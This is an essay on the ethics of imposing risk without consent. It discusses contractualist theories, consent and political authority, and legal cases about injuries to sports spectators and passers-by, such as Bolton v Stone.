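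Frick (2015) defends the ex ante view in *Contractualism and social risk*. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* summarises it as the rule that we should satisfy the strongest individual claim, where a claim's strength depends on the policy's expected value to the person making it. Expected value is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. The method never adds one person's claim to another's, so small benefits to many people can't outweigh one person's strong objection.

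Fried imagines a new vaccine against AIDS that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing the person who takes it. Anyone more likely than that to die of AIDS has a better chance of living with the vaccine, so ex ante they all have a claim in favour of it. Ex post, one of them is dead, and her family can object that the policy killed her. But an ex post contractualist can still approve of the vaccine, because without it thousands of others would have died, each with an equally strong complaint.

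Ex post contractualists have more trouble with activities that are merely convenient. If a country allows people to drive to the cinema, somebody will die on the way, and nobody would suffer a comparable loss by staying at home. *The Luckless and the Doomed* defends the ex post view as viable but concedes that it seems to forbid a range of acceptable and valuable activities. This is the paralysis problem again, because each future victim could veto the activity.

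But the ex ante view can also give strange results. Hansson describes a gas leak in a chemical factory. The managers can send in the only man able to repair it, who would have a 90 per cent chance of dying, or they can let the gas out, which would give each of 10,000 people nearby a 0.1 per cent chance of dying. The repairman's claim is 900 times as strong as any neighbour's, so on the ex ante view the managers should let the gas out. About ten people would then die on average, compared with 0.9 if the repairman went in. Hansson argues that a rational person might spare the repairman, since sending him may be unfair. However, comparing the sizes of the two risks leaves out that the repairman chose to work with dangerous gas, while the neighbours are outsiders.

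Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, also objects that the ex ante view gives moral weight to irrelevant information about who people are. Suppose a city adopts a safety policy that will kill one resident in a million, and nobody knows who it will be. Everyone's prospects are good, so the ex ante view permits the policy. Then a clerk opens a file and finds that the victim will be a Mr Hall. His chance of dying has gone from almost nothing to certainty, so on this view his claim now outweighs everyone else's. The policy is no longer permissible, although neither the policy nor its victim has changed.

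*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes that we discount a complaint only for objective risk, which is chance in the world itself, and not for epistemic risk, which comes from our ignorance. If the valve under Mr Hall's kitchen is already faulty, he is certain to die, rather than being one of a million people who each have a small chance of dying. His complaint therefore has its full weight whether or not the clerk opens the file. But hidden facts of this kind lie behind many accidents and allergic reactions, so the proposal may bring back part of the ex post view's trouble with everyday risks.

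Suikkanen suggests considering both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they have to live under. John (2014) had already concluded in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* that the ex ante view identifies something important but may not fit all our moral intuitions.

The two views also treat victims differently after an accident. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer argues that the ex ante view can't explain why the victims of useful but risky practices should be compensated. If the dead woman's good prospects justified the policy to her, her bad luck doesn't seem to give her family a complaint. Most people would think the family should get some compensation, and Fletcher agrees when the risk was not reciprocal.

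### Would they have agreed?

A defender of the consent account might explain why outsiders may be exposed to ordinary risks by saying that sensible people would have agreed to them if asked. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, gives the example of an unconscious hospital patient who needs a blood transfusion. She can't consent, but it seems to matter that she would if she were awake.

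Ronald Dworkin objected to Rawls's use of a hypothetical contract, and Enoch adapts the objection to argue that hypothetical consent is "no consent at all", rather than a weaker form of it. Consent works because the holder of a right does something with it. If a man uses his neighbour's car without asking, he cannot defend himself by saying that she would have lent it to him, just as a thirsty person is not helped by knowing that there would have been water under other conditions.

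Enoch also sets out a subtler objection:

1. Suppose the doctors may give the transfusion because the patient would have consented.
2. She would have consented because of certain reasons, such as her wish to go on living.
3. So those reasons are what ultimately permit the transfusion.
4. Her hypothetical consent therefore does no work.

He accepts the argument as far as step 3 but denies that step 4 follows. A substance may dissolve in water because of any of several physical structures. A biologist who wants to know why it gets into a cell may need to know only that it dissolves, and the particular structure would be a distraction. In the same way, the patient might have agreed because she is afraid of death, because she loves her family or because she wants to finish a philosophy paper, but the doctors need to know only that she would have agreed.

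He supports this by comparing her with a second unconscious patient, a Christian Scientist whose religion forbids transfusions. It might be just as good for him to survive, and he too has neither agreed nor refused. Yet the cases seem to differ morally, and the natural explanation is that she would have consented and he would not.

Enoch's defence is less useful for risks to strangers. The doctors are asking what this particular patient would want, but a promoter who says that any rational person would accept the risk of a boxer falling on him is not asking what the man on the pavement would want. Enoch accepts that his reply may fail when we ask what someone would agree to if they were rational, because we are then already asking what reasons there are to agree.

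Hansson also doubts that asking what everyone would accept can settle which risks to allow. Some people are cautious and others are bold, and nobody has shown that they would all agree. If we assume they all use the same decision rule, the answer comes from the rule and not from their agreement.

Enoch distinguishes sovereignty, which is roughly having the final say over one's life, from non-alienation, which is roughly living in a way that fits one's deepest commitments. He thinks hypothetical consent can serve non-alienation but not sovereignty. So if the promoter knows the man well and is right that he wouldn't mind, the promoter has respected the man's values but has not given him a say.

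### A million people and their gas

A numerical example shows where the principles conflict. A city of a million people runs its own gas supply, which every household uses. Each resident has an independent one-in-a-million chance of dying from a gas leak in any year. On average, one person dies each year, and the chance of at least one death in a given year is about 63 per cent.

In the first version, Shared Savings, the cheap gas saves every resident £50 a year, or £50 million altogether. In Ten Owners, the pipes and leaks are the same, but the gas only passes through the city on its way to a port. Ten owners who live elsewhere make £5 million each, and the residents get nothing. In One Store, the residents again save £50 each and the pipes no longer leak, but the gas sits in a single store under the city, which has a one-in-a-million chance each year of exploding and killing everybody.

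The table uses a common form of the ex post view, which discounts a complaint by the probability that someone will have that complaint.

| | Shared Savings | Ten Owners | One Store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sum | £50 million against one expected death | £50 million against one expected death | £50 million against one expected death |
| Reciprocal risk | Permits, without damages | Permits, with damages | Permits, without damages |
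| Equitable system | Permits | Forbids | Permits, judging by each person's own odds |
| Ex ante | Permits | Probably permits | Permits |
| Ex post | Forbids | Forbids | Permits |

The simple sum can't distinguish the three versions. Each principle about individuals handles at least one of them badly.

The ex post view seems too strict in Shared Savings. Turning off the gas would cost no resident more than £50, whereas leaving it on will probably kill somebody. But nearly everyone would choose to have the gas, including the person who will die from it, as long as she doesn't know it will be her.

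In Ten Owners, Fletcher's test requires the owners to pay the bereaved families, because the residents impose no similar risk on them, but it lets the owners keep the gas flowing. The ex ante view does worse. A resident who would happily run a one-in-a-million risk to save £50 can hardly say that her claim against the risk is stronger than an owner's claim to £5 million. Asking for £25 each wouldn't help the residents, since that would cost every owner £2.5 million and no resident would lose more than £25 by going without. The owners could lose this argument only if they were already so rich that the money meant little to them. Hansson's principle is more plausible, because its answer depends on what the residents themselves get out of the arrangement.

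One Store is the hardest to judge. Each resident has the same chance of dying as in Shared Savings and saves the same amount, so the two are equivalent on the ex ante view. The ex post view favours One Store by a wide margin, because complaints are considered one person at a time, and the chance that anyone will have that complaint has dropped from 63 per cent to one in a million. On this view, it makes no difference that 999,999 other people would die with her.

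Hansson's discussion of averages suggests one reason for treating One Store differently. If a seat belt rule is expected to save a hundred lives a year, it will save about a hundred, because there are so many accidents that luck evens out. Likewise, Shared Savings will kill about a hundred people over a century, give or take twenty. One Store will most likely kill nobody over the same century, but it has about a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. Hansson says that luck can't even out for a nuclear war or a major ecological threat to human life, and the same is true of a city that can explode only once.

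Compensation also fails in One Store. After a leak, the city can support the victim's children, but the explosion would destroy the city and kill the children. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* argues that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm that people could not realistically repair. Nobody can repair a death, but people can do a good deal for any survivors.

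An individual resident, such as a mother of two, can also object to One Store on her own behalf. In Shared Savings, the chance that she and both of her children will die from leaks in the same year is one in a million million million. In One Store it is one in a million. She cares whether her children outlive her, and probably whether her friends and her city do, and One Store puts all of these at risk together. So someone can object to catastrophes without adding up the deaths. This may not capture the whole objection, though, since a man with no family or friends would still have reason to think that the death of a million people was worse than his own.

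Fried argues that the principles philosophers offer in place of cost-benefit analysis are mostly versions of it. Her definition includes calculations that give extra weight to fairness, which makes her claim hard to refute. Anyone who thinks the explosion would be worse than a single leak because more people would die is counting people, which contractualists set out to avoid. But Ten Owners shows that an unweighted sum is also inadequate, and Fried accepts that contractualists could justify departing from one.

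### What to say to the man on the pavement

The man on the pavement didn't consent to being hit by a deliberate punch, a falling boxer or a falling roof tile, but the three cases differ in whether someone could justify the risk to him.

No one can justify the punch to the man, because it is almost certain to hurt him and gives him nothing. The risk from a falling tile is different, because he walks under roofs every day and sleeps under one, and he would be worse off if nobody could mend them. If the roofer has tied down his tools and put up a barrier, the man has no good reason to object to the small remaining risk.

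The falling boxer is a closer case, and the size of the risk alone doesn't settle it. Suppose the chance that a boxer will land on the outsider is only one in a million, the same risk each resident runs in Shared Savings. Even that is too much when he gains nothing from the match and the promoters could move the platform back. The promoters could defend the risk much more easily if the ring were already in the middle of a large field and only an extraordinary accident could bring a boxer as far as the road.

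But when the question changes from consent to justification, the man loses the power to give or refuse consent for a bad reason or for none. Other people can decide without him whether the risk is justified and then tell him that he ought to be satisfied. The promoters have already sold the tickets, so they are likely to find their own arguments convincing. For gas supplies and traffic, most people would not leave that decision to the gas company or the drivers, and they expect a government to make it.

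## The view that a public can authorise risks by collective decision

Suppose the promoters ask the town council for a licence to hold their Thursday bouts beside the pavement. The council calls a public meeting, where the man who walks home that way speaks against the bouts. It orders the promoters to move the platform back and insure against injuries, and approves the bouts by seven votes to four. A month later, despite the precautions, a boxer falls through the ropes and bruises the man's shoulder.

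If the risk was permissible only with the man's consent, the promoters have wronged him, because he plainly refused. On the authorisation account they haven't, because the council had the right to decide the matter for the town, even though he didn't agree. A person who consents decides what happens to his own claims, perhaps foolishly, whereas under authority somebody else decides, and his disagreement doesn't cancel the decision.

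A licence might give the man a duty not to interfere, for instance by sawing through the legs of the platform. It might also remove his claim that the promoters not expose him to this risk. An argument that he has the duty may not show that he has lost the claim.

### Consent by living somewhere

One old explanation of the council's authority relies on people's consent to the government rather than to the boxing. Locke (1689), in the *Second Treatise of Government*, held that nobody can come under political power without his consent, but that once people have agreed to form a community, the majority decides for all of them. He argued that if every decision needed everyone's agreement, illness and business would keep enough people away from the assembly to prevent any decision.

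Few people can remember agreeing to join a community, so Locke adds that consent can be tacit. Anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or merely travels freely on its highways, as the man on the pavement does when he walks home, consents to obey its laws while doing so.

Hume, in *Of the Original Contract*, replied in 1748 that staying somewhere can express consent only if a person thinks he has a choice. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages can't just leave his country. Hume compares him to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and would have to jump into the ocean to escape the captain's rule. Hume thought consent was the best foundation a government could have, but that governments had almost never had it. Even in the English Revolution of 1688, a majority of seven hundred people settled the succession for nearly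 ten million.

Tacit consent does exist. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, gives the example of a chairman who tells his board that the next meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, and asks for objections. Members who stay silent have consented. According to Simmons, silence counts as consent only if the following are true:

1. The person knows what is happening and that it calls for his consent or refusal.
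2. He has a reasonable period in which to object, and knows how to do it.
3. He knows when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting would not cost him dearly.

If the chairman at a meeting asked objectors to signal by cutting off an arm at the elbow, their silence would not show that they consented. Living in a country also fails most of the conditions for silence to count as consent. Nobody asks people on a given day whether they accept their government, and the usual way to refuse would be to emigrate. Voting does not establish consent either, since many people vote without meaning to consent to anything. Simmons concludes that in most modern states consent obliges only a small minority to obey. Edmundson (2011) calls this the "problem of massive nonconsent".

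The council's public meeting comes much closer to meeting the conditions, but the man used it to object.

Puryear (2019), in *Consent by Residence*, defends the old view that people can consent by residing somewhere. At a port terminal in Barbados, he read on a sign that anyone who entered consented to a search. He only wanted to see the city and had no intention of consenting, but he thinks he consented by walking in. He also argues that people can consent without knowing it if they could reasonably be expected to know, and that they can stay somewhere voluntarily even if they couldn't have left.

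This may cover a passenger who wakes up on Hume's ship and is delighted to be at sea. It is less convincing for one who would go home if there were a boat. Another difficulty is that the authorities could set terms on their sign because they already controlled the terminal. If the promoters hung a similar sign over the pavement, it would change nothing, because the pavement isn't theirs. A state that tells people to accept its laws or leave must likewise already have the right to set terms for living there, which is the right that people's consent was supposed to explain.

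Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, offers a more modest reading, on which tacit consent is a reasonable presumption that a person has actually consented, which that person can rebut. This would help the council with residents who said nothing, but not with the man on the pavement, who has rebutted the presumption.

### Refusals that don't count

Consent given under threat doesn't count. Estlund (2005), in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, asks why the same shouldn't be true of some refusals to consent.

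In Estlund's example, a plane has crashed and a flight attendant who is trying to help the injured tells a passenger, Joe, to do as she says. It would be wrong of Joe to refuse. If authority always required consent, Joe could escape the attendant's authority by despicably refusing. Estlund thinks the refusal is null, so Joe is under her authority just as if he had agreed. Estlund calls this normative consent. It is a kind of hypothetical consent, but it depends on what a person ought to have agreed to if asked, not on what he would have agreed to. Nobody needs to have asked Joe, because his answer would have made no difference.

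Estlund distinguishes authority from good advice. Suppose the flight attendant tells Joe to fetch bandages, and he correctly thinks it would be better to secure the drinking water first. Unless the stakes are very high, he should still fetch the bandages, because she is in charge. Likewise, a state that collects taxes for defence won't always share the burden quite fairly. If it makes a proper and competent effort to be fair, it would be wrong to refuse its authority, so people have to pay even when it has made a mistake.

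This may be enough to stop the man from sawing through the platform. But it doesn't obviously give the promoters permission to endanger him, because Estlund accepts that many wrongful refusals still count. If a friend who has often lent you her car asks to borrow yours, it may be wrong to refuse, but she still can't take your car. This is even clearer when someone refuses to be touched. But a flatmate who never agrees to any music on the stereo eventually loses the power to forbid it. Estlund admits that he doesn't know exactly what separates these cases. He points out that authority only creates a duty to obey, and doesn't by itself permit anyone to interfere with a person's body or property.

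Exposing someone to a slight risk of being hit by a falling boxer lies somewhere between the cases of the stereo and the unwanted touch. Normative consent is therefore a better argument for obeying the council than for letting it decide whether boxers may risk falling on outsiders.

Edmundson denies that it vindicates even a duty to obey the state. Maring (2017), in *Occam's Razor and Non-Voluntarist Accounts of Political Authority*, argues that all accounts that do not base authority on consent fail. Maring describes a group in desperate trouble, as in a zombie film, where somebody takes charge and gives the right orders. The others ought to do what she says, but that may be only because those are the right things to do, and if so, we need not suppose that she has any authority. Estlund's bandage example partly answers this, since Joe ought to follow an order that he knows is second best.

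### A rule about who makes the rules

Simmons thinks that Locke mistook an act that may create an obligation for an act of consent. A man who joins a baseball game may have to accept the umpire's decisions without ever having agreed to do so, and the traveller on the highway is in a similar position. If the traveller owes the state obedience, the reason is fairness or gratitude, because he enjoys benefits that the state provides.

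Tosi bases authority on the fairness version, the principle of fair play, but he first has to explain how a new law can bind people before it has given anybody a benefit to repay. He answers that a scheme can have rules about who may change its rules. Suppose villagers who share a well give one of them, Jones, the power to choose who does emergency repairs. Each villager owes it to the others to follow the rules, including that one, so if Jones picks a neighbour on Tuesday, the neighbour has a duty that he didn't have on Monday. A legislature has the same kind of power on a much larger scale.

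On this account a licence could have both effects, because the power Tosi describes can alter people's rights as well as give them duties. But he requires the scheme's benefits to be worth the burdens it imposes, and both to be distributed fairly. The man doesn't have to benefit from the match itself. He uses the town's streets, drains and fire brigade, and he is probably better off under a council that can approve some events he dislikes than under one that needs everybody's agreement. If the council kept approving dangerous events in his street and never in the councillors' own, he could fairly say that the scheme no longer met these conditions.

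### Aircraft, bacteria and nuclear waste

Governments make real decisions of this kind, and they often give the people at risk something in return.

Aircraft are the simplest case, because they may fly over anyone. Under section 76 of the UK's Civil Aviation Act 1982, a landowner can't sue for trespass or nuisance merely because an aircraft flies over his land at a reasonable height and within the rules of the air. But if an aircraft, or anything that falls from it, injures somebody or damages property on the ground, the victim can claim damages without proving that anyone was careless, unless his own negligence contributed. Parliament had made much the same rules in 1920, when very few of the people it governed had flown.

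Unlike Fletcher's test of reciprocal risk, the Act also settles whether planes may fly over people who object. It takes away landowners' legal claim against the flight but gives them a stronger claim if the plane crashes. A family whose only complaint is the ordinary noise of planes overhead benefits less from this exchange.

In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Some scientists feared that dangerous bacteria might escape. The city council held hearings, asked for a moratorium on the riskier experiments and set up a review board of local residents, most of whom knew little about the subject. After months of hearing from scientists on both sides, the board advised in January 1977 that the work could go ahead under the federal guidelines with extra safeguards, and the council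 passed an ordinance to that effect in February. Residents received no money, but they gained stricter precautions and a city committee to oversee the laboratories.

One could reasonably object that the board lacked expertise, but its members lived near the laboratories and their careers did not depend on the work there. The scientists knew more about bacteria but wanted to do the research.

Governments have tried deciding where to store nuclear waste both with and without the people who live nearby. In 1987 the United States Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to investigate for a permanent store. In 2002 it overrode the state's formal objection, but the store never opened. Many officials have since favoured "consent-based siting", in which a government looks for a community willing to take the waste. Finland gives the proposed host municipality a veto. The council of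 Eurajoki, a municipality that already had nuclear reactors, voted for a store in 2000, and the national parliament approved it the following year.

| | Who decided | Who faced the risk | What they received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overflight in the UK | Parliament | Everyone on the ground | Damages without proof of negligence |
| Recombinant DNA in Cambridge | The city council, advised by a board of residents | Residents, and people in neighbouring towns | Extra safeguards and local oversight |
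| Nuclear waste in Finland | The municipal council, then the national parliament | People near the site, and their descendants | A local veto, tax revenue and jobs |

Eurajoki consented to the nuclear waste store only in a loose sense, because the majority's decision also bound residents who opposed it. A local veto changes which majority decides. The Finnish councillors had to live with the result of their own vote, whereas the Congress that overrode Nevada's objection consisted mostly of members representing people far from Yucca Mountain.

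### People near an experiment

Medical researchers ask for individual consent. A volunteer in a drug trial hears about the risks, signs a form and can withdraw at any time. Her husband usually signs nothing, although the trial may put him at risk too. Someone who receives a live vaccine can pass the virus on at home, and someone who stops taking HIV drugs to test a possible cure may infect a partner.

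Nir Eyal and colleagues described the regulation of risks to these bystanders as unsettled in 2019. One practical difficulty is that researchers can ask the husband, an identifiable person with a great deal at stake, but they can't ask everybody who will sit near the volunteer on a bus. An ethics committee has to judge whether the risk to those passengers is acceptable. Even if it judges well, it usually answers to a hospital or a university, so the passengers have less reason to treat its decision as their own than the people of Cambridge had with their council's.

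The problem is far greater with laboratory work on pathogens that could start a pandemic. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani criticised experiments that create new strains of influenza able to spread between mammals. They used a rate of about two accidental infections per thousand years of work in a high-containment laboratory. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have 0.2 expected infections and about an 18 per cent chance of at least one. If one in ten such infections led to widespread transmission, the chance of an outbreak would be about 2 per cent.

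Lipsitch and Galvani appealed to the Nuremberg Code, the principles for experiments on human beings that American judges set out in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors. The Code requires an experiment to promise benefits that no other method could provide, and they argued that researchers could learn much of what they needed by safer methods. Their use of the Code is unusual because the Code protects the subjects of an experiment, and most victims of an outbreak would have nothing to do with the laboratory. But it is hard to see why people who never volunteered should have less protection than those who did.

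Later in 2014 the US government paused funding for some experiments of this kind, and lifted the pause in 2017. Both decisions affected people in other countries, since a pandemic would have spread beyond the United States.

### Foreigners, descendants and dissenters

Locke's argument shows why one country's vote can't cancel the claims of people in another. He says any number of people may form a community because this doesn't injure the freedom of everyone else, who are left as they were. People who catch an engineered virus from a foreign laboratory have not been left as they were. Tosi mentions rights that a legitimate state holds against foreigners, but his example, a right that they not interfere in its internal affairs, doesn't permit the state to spread diseases among them.

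Foreigners who live in the country are easier to include. Locke thinks they must obey its laws although they are not members, and Hume says a foreigner who settles somewhere knowing its government and laws gives the truest form of tacit consent. So the residents most likely to have consented may be ones who cannot vote. The principle of fair play can also apply to foreign residents while they share the benefits and burdens, but a government that put them at risk because it was convenient would fail the principle's condition of fairness.

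People who don't yet exist can neither consent nor vote. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that our forebears could not have had authority to consent for us, and Locke says that a father can no more give away his son's liberty than anybody else's. Hume imagines each human generation dying before the next arrives, as with silkworms or butterflies, so that the newcomers could choose their own government. Because human generations in fact overlap, he thinks each person has to fit into existing arrangements.

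This is tolerable for most laws. A woman born in Cambridge in 1980 inherited the ordinance of 1977, but she could later campaign to repeal it, and in the meantime she benefited from the city's other institutions. Buried nuclear waste is different, because her descendants could repeal the law and still have the waste. But the waste already exists, and leaving it in surface ponds would also endanger them. A government can defend burying it as the safest way to handle a problem they will inherit anyway. That defence doesn't apply to producing more waste to make today's electricity cheaper.

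Living people who lose the vote can at least object, but this may not help them. Suppose that a town of 1,000 households will receive £2 million, or £2,000 each, for hosting a waste depot. The hundred households next to it will each lose £10,000 in the value of their homes. They vote against it and lose by 900 to 100. Even a free and honest vote would not make this distribution fair. The town could give each of the hundred households £10,000 first, then divide the remaining £1 million equally among all 1,000, leaving every household £1,000 better off. Because a fairer arrangement was easy to find, the hundred were not wrong to refuse the one on offer, and on Estlund's theory a refusal is null only if it is wrong. On Tosi's theory the depot is one burden among many, and the hundred might have to accept it if the town's decisions generally treated them well.

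The hardest decisions are those that could destroy the public that makes them. In One Store, the gas under the city had a one-in-a-million chance each year of exploding and killing all the city's residents. Simmons quotes Locke's view that a man has no power over his own life, and so cannot agree to put himself under another's absolute and arbitrary power. If governments get their powers from the people, this might seem to forbid any government from gambling with its citizens' lives, but that would also rule out ordinary gas pipes, which will kill somebody.

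A better argument in the same spirit starts from the purpose of government. Locke says that people give the majority only the power needed for the purposes they unite for, which he describes as comfortable, safe and peaceable living. Gas pipes serve those purposes, although they kill some people. An explosion that killed everybody would defeat those purposes entirely, so only a much more serious need could justify even a small chance of one.

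People also have less reason to accept an authority whose mistakes they can't correct. Voters can remove a council and a parliament can repeal its laws, but the explosion in One Store would leave no voters and no council. Estlund accepts that Joe would not have to obey the flight attendant's orders if they were too badly mistaken. The residents would learn that the decision was that badly mistaken only when it killed them, so anyone challenging it would have to do so while the risk still seemed worth taking.

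A public can't always avoid such risks. Suppose a city lies below a cracked dam, and the only possible repair has a small chance of bursting it. Leaving the dam alone might also drown everyone, so somebody has to choose, and the residents have a better claim to do so than the engineers who hope to win the contract. The residents in One Store, by contrast, would be accepting the risk for themselves, their children and any visitors in order to save £50 a year each.

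## Spectators and passers-by in the law of sport

When a ball hits a spectator or passer-by, a judge may have to decide whether that person must bear the loss, and the defendant will often argue that they accepted the risk. Accounts of permission disagree about whom this defence covers. On the consent account, it covers only people who choose to play. Strudler's assumption of risk also covers people who knowingly come close to the game, and Benbaji and Statman's looser idea of waiver might cover still more.

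Most of the relevant cases are negligence claims, in which the injured person has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care. The defendant can win by showing that he took all the care he owed, or by arguing that even if he was careless, she had agreed to put up with it. Only the second defence, which lawyers call *volenti non fit injuria* ("to a willing person, injury is not done"), relies on a waiver.

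### Players

In *Knight v. Jewett* (1992), a Supreme Court of California case, guests at a Super Bowl party played touch football on a dirt lot at half-time, with four or five on each side and no discussion of the rules. Michael Jewett ran into Kendra Knight, who told him not to play so rough or she would have to stop. On the next play he knocked her over and stepped on her hand. Three operations failed to repair her little finger, and she lost the finger.

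Knight has a strong case on the consent account. She thought she had joined a gentle game, she said so just before the injury, and by her account Jewett seemed to accept that. Unlike Paolo, who wanted experienced poker players to change an established game for him, Knight was helping to settle what kind of game they were playing.

She lost. Justice George, writing for a majority on this point, held that it didn't matter what she had known or agreed to. A player is liable to another only if he injures her on purpose or acts so recklessly that his conduct is "totally outside the range of the ordinary activity" of the sport. Jewett had been careless at most, as players in a fast game often are. George thought people would stop playing vigorously if every careless collision could lead to damages.

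He rejected the idea that people who take part in a dangerous activity consent to other people's negligence. Drivers know that others may be careless, but they don't excuse that carelessness by getting into a car. A player's ignorance doesn't help him either. A beginner who falls over a bump on a ski run has no claim against the resort. An expert who knows that the resort neglects its towropes still has a claim if one of them injures him.

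Three of the seven judges preferred consent as the basis. Justice Kennard cited the state's civil code, under which a person who consents to an act is not wronged by it. She would have sent the case to trial because the guests had different ideas about how rough the game would be. Justices Panelli and Baxter accepted her principle but thought anyone who plays any kind of football accepts the risk of injury from physical contact.

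The majority's view is closer to the account based on rules, since what Jewett was allowed to do depended on the sport rather than on Knight's will. But George was describing what players owe one another, and Knight was a player only because she chose to be.

### People who came to watch

In *Wooldridge v Sumner*, which the English Court of Appeal decided in 1962, a horse injured a photographer working at a horse show. He was on a bench inside the ring, while the public sat behind barriers. He had little experience of horses and was taking little interest in the competition. When the horse galloped towards the bench, he tried to pull a director of his company out of the way but stepped or fell back into its path, and it knocked him down. According to ICLR's headnote to the law report, he was a non-paying spectator and the rider had taken a corner too fast.

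The court found for the rider's side because it did not think the rider had been negligent, not because the photographer had agreed to anything. Spectators have to accept the mistakes competitors make while trying to win, unless a competitor recklessly disregards their safety. The court said, in a passage quoted in *Wooldridge v Sumner and Another*, that a competitor can't normally use the *volenti* defence against a spectator, who comes to see skill and expects competitors to exercise it. *Wooldridge v Sumner* explains that the defence requires consent to a lack of reasonable care, given with full knowledge of the risk. It is hard to see how a man with so little experience of horses could have given such consent.

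In *Wilks v Cheltenham Homeguard Motor Cycle and Light Car Club* (1971), Lord Justice Edmund Davies described the duty to spectators in more ordinary terms. The crowd expects a motorcycle racer to try to win, but he must still take reasonable care in the circumstances, and the stress of the race excuses only some lapses.

American judges came closer to treating a ticket as a waiver. In 1929 Benjamin Cardozo, then New York's chief judge, ruled against a young man hurt on a ride at Coney Island. Cardozo compared him to a spectator at a ball game, who accepts the chance of being hit by the ball, and added that "the timorous may stay at home". According to the California Court of Appeal's *Summer J. v. United States Baseball Federation* (2020), this was consistent with the baseball rule, under which a professional team isn't liable when a ball or bat leaves the field and injures a fan, so long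 as the team has taken minimal precautions.

The precautions are mostly screens. In 1935 the California Supreme Court required enough screened seats for everybody likely to ask for one on an ordinary day. New York's highest court held in 1981 that a ballpark need only screen the area behind home plate, where the danger is greatest. Screened seats make the rule easier to defend than Cardozo's remark, because a cautious fan can sit behind the screen and a fan who sits elsewhere has some real choice.

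Summer J. was 12 when she went to watch trials for the American national team at a stadium in Long Beach in 2013. She looked away for a moment, and a hard-hit foul ball struck her in the face and damaged her optic nerve. She argued that the netting was too narrow and gave her a false sense of security. She also wanted to argue that the organisers had put seats closer to the field than recommended and distracted spectators with bright advertisements and fast Wi-Fi.

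The trial judge dismissed the claim, reasoning that foul balls are an inherent risk of watching baseball and that a lack of netting doesn't increase it. The Court of Appeal reversed, holding that an organiser must avoid adding to the danger and must also take reasonable steps to reduce it, if these would not alter the nature of the game. An earlier court had said that baseball would be impossible to play if no foul balls went into the stands. But in December 2019 the commissioner of Major League Baseball had announced that all thirty teams would extend their nets well past the dugouts, where the players sit, which made it difficult to argue that longer nets would ruin the sport.

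The ruling let Summer J. continue her case but didn't decide whether anybody was liable. The California Supreme Court refused to review it, according to *U.S. Baseball strikes out at Supreme Court* (2020) by Horvitz & Levy, the law firm that had asked for the review. The firm's *Sports Venues Must Take Reasonable Steps to Protect Spectator Safety* (2022) reports that another California appeal court later followed the ruling in the case of a college spectator who had neither a protective net nor a warning.

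An organiser can owe spectators more than a player does. In a 1938 case that George discussed in *Knight*, a batter accidentally let go of his bat and it hit a woman walking through the stands. The jury cleared the batter but held the stadium's owner liable. Batters can't avoid sometimes losing their grip, but an owner can put up a screen without changing the game. The boxing promoters are in the same position as the owner because they, unlike the boxers, can move the platform.

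### A man fetching a sandwich

In the New York Appellate Division's *Sutton v Eastern N.Y. Youth Soccer Assn., Inc* (2004), James Sutton was injured at his son's soccer tournament while he was not watching play. It was a very hot morning in May 1999, and after his son's second game he walked to a tent that the team had put up for shade, 30 to 40 yards behind a goal line. He was taking a sandwich out of his son's cooler when a ball kicked by a 16-year-old from another team, who was warming up, knocked him off his feet and injured his knee.

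Sutton sued the boy, the clubs and the organisers. He argued that he was not a voluntary spectator at that moment, because no game was in progress on that field and he was well away from it. The judges held that assumption of risk can apply to "spectators and bystanders who are not actively engaged in watching". They stressed that he had come as a spectator, had spent hours among hundreds of players on at least five fields, and had seen the boys kicking balls as he walked past. He had also watched soccer for more than 14 years.

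He also argued that the team had increased the danger by pitching the tent behind a goal, which invited him to stand there. The judges agreed that standing there might well be more dangerous than standing on the touchline, but thought it made no difference because he could have stayed at the side of the field. They compared him to a baseball fan who leaves his seat for the lavatory and crosses an unprotected area on the way.

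### Outside the ground

George Castle was driving his taxi past the St Augustine's golf links in Kent when a ball smashed the windscreen and he lost an eye. The *Taranaki Daily News* article "Loss of an Eye" (1922) reports that he sued the golfer, Chapman, and the company that ran the links. Chapman had gone to Australia, and the company said Chapman was entirely responsible. Mr Justice Sankey awarded Castle £450.

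The layout of the course counted against the company. LawTeacher's *Castle v St Augustine's Links* (2019) reports that balls often landed on the road because one hole was so close to it. *Hosel rockets* (Cochrane, 2025) identifies the hole as the 13th. The wrong was a public nuisance, roughly an activity that endangers or obstructs the public at large. In a later case about a sliced golf shot, the judge in the City of New York Municipal Court (1933) could find only *Castle* as a precedent for a ball hitting somebody outside a course.

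The best-known of these cases is *Bolton v Stone* (1951), which the House of Lords decided. In August 1947 Bessie Stone was standing in the road outside her house in Cheetham Hill when a ball from the local cricket ground hit her. It had travelled almost 100 yards and cleared a fence whose top was 17 feet above the pitch. The club had played there since about 1864, and the houses dated from 1910. She sued the club's committee and members but not the batsman.

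Balls were rarely hit out of the cricket ground. Lord Porter thought that witnesses had proved six such hits in 38 years. *Stone v. Bolton*, the earlier appeal, records one club member's estimate of about six in 28 years, and *Bolton v. Stone* gives a figure of some six in over thirty years. A neighbour whose house was nearer the pitch said that balls had hit it or landed in the yard five or six times in the last few years, but Porter found his evidence vague.

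Even at Porter's figure, a ball would reach the road about once every six years. If one in fifty of those balls hit somebody, which is only a guess, there would be an injury about once every three hundred years.

The trial judge found for the club, the Court of Appeal found for Stone, and the House of Lords restored the first decision. Porter admitted that an accident was foreseeable, but noted that drivers and pilots can foresee accidents too. He conceded that the comparison was imperfect, because a driver does everything he can to avoid a crash, whereas a batsman would be delighted to hit the ball out of the ground. Still, he held that people are negligent only if an injury is probable enough for a reasonable person to expect it.

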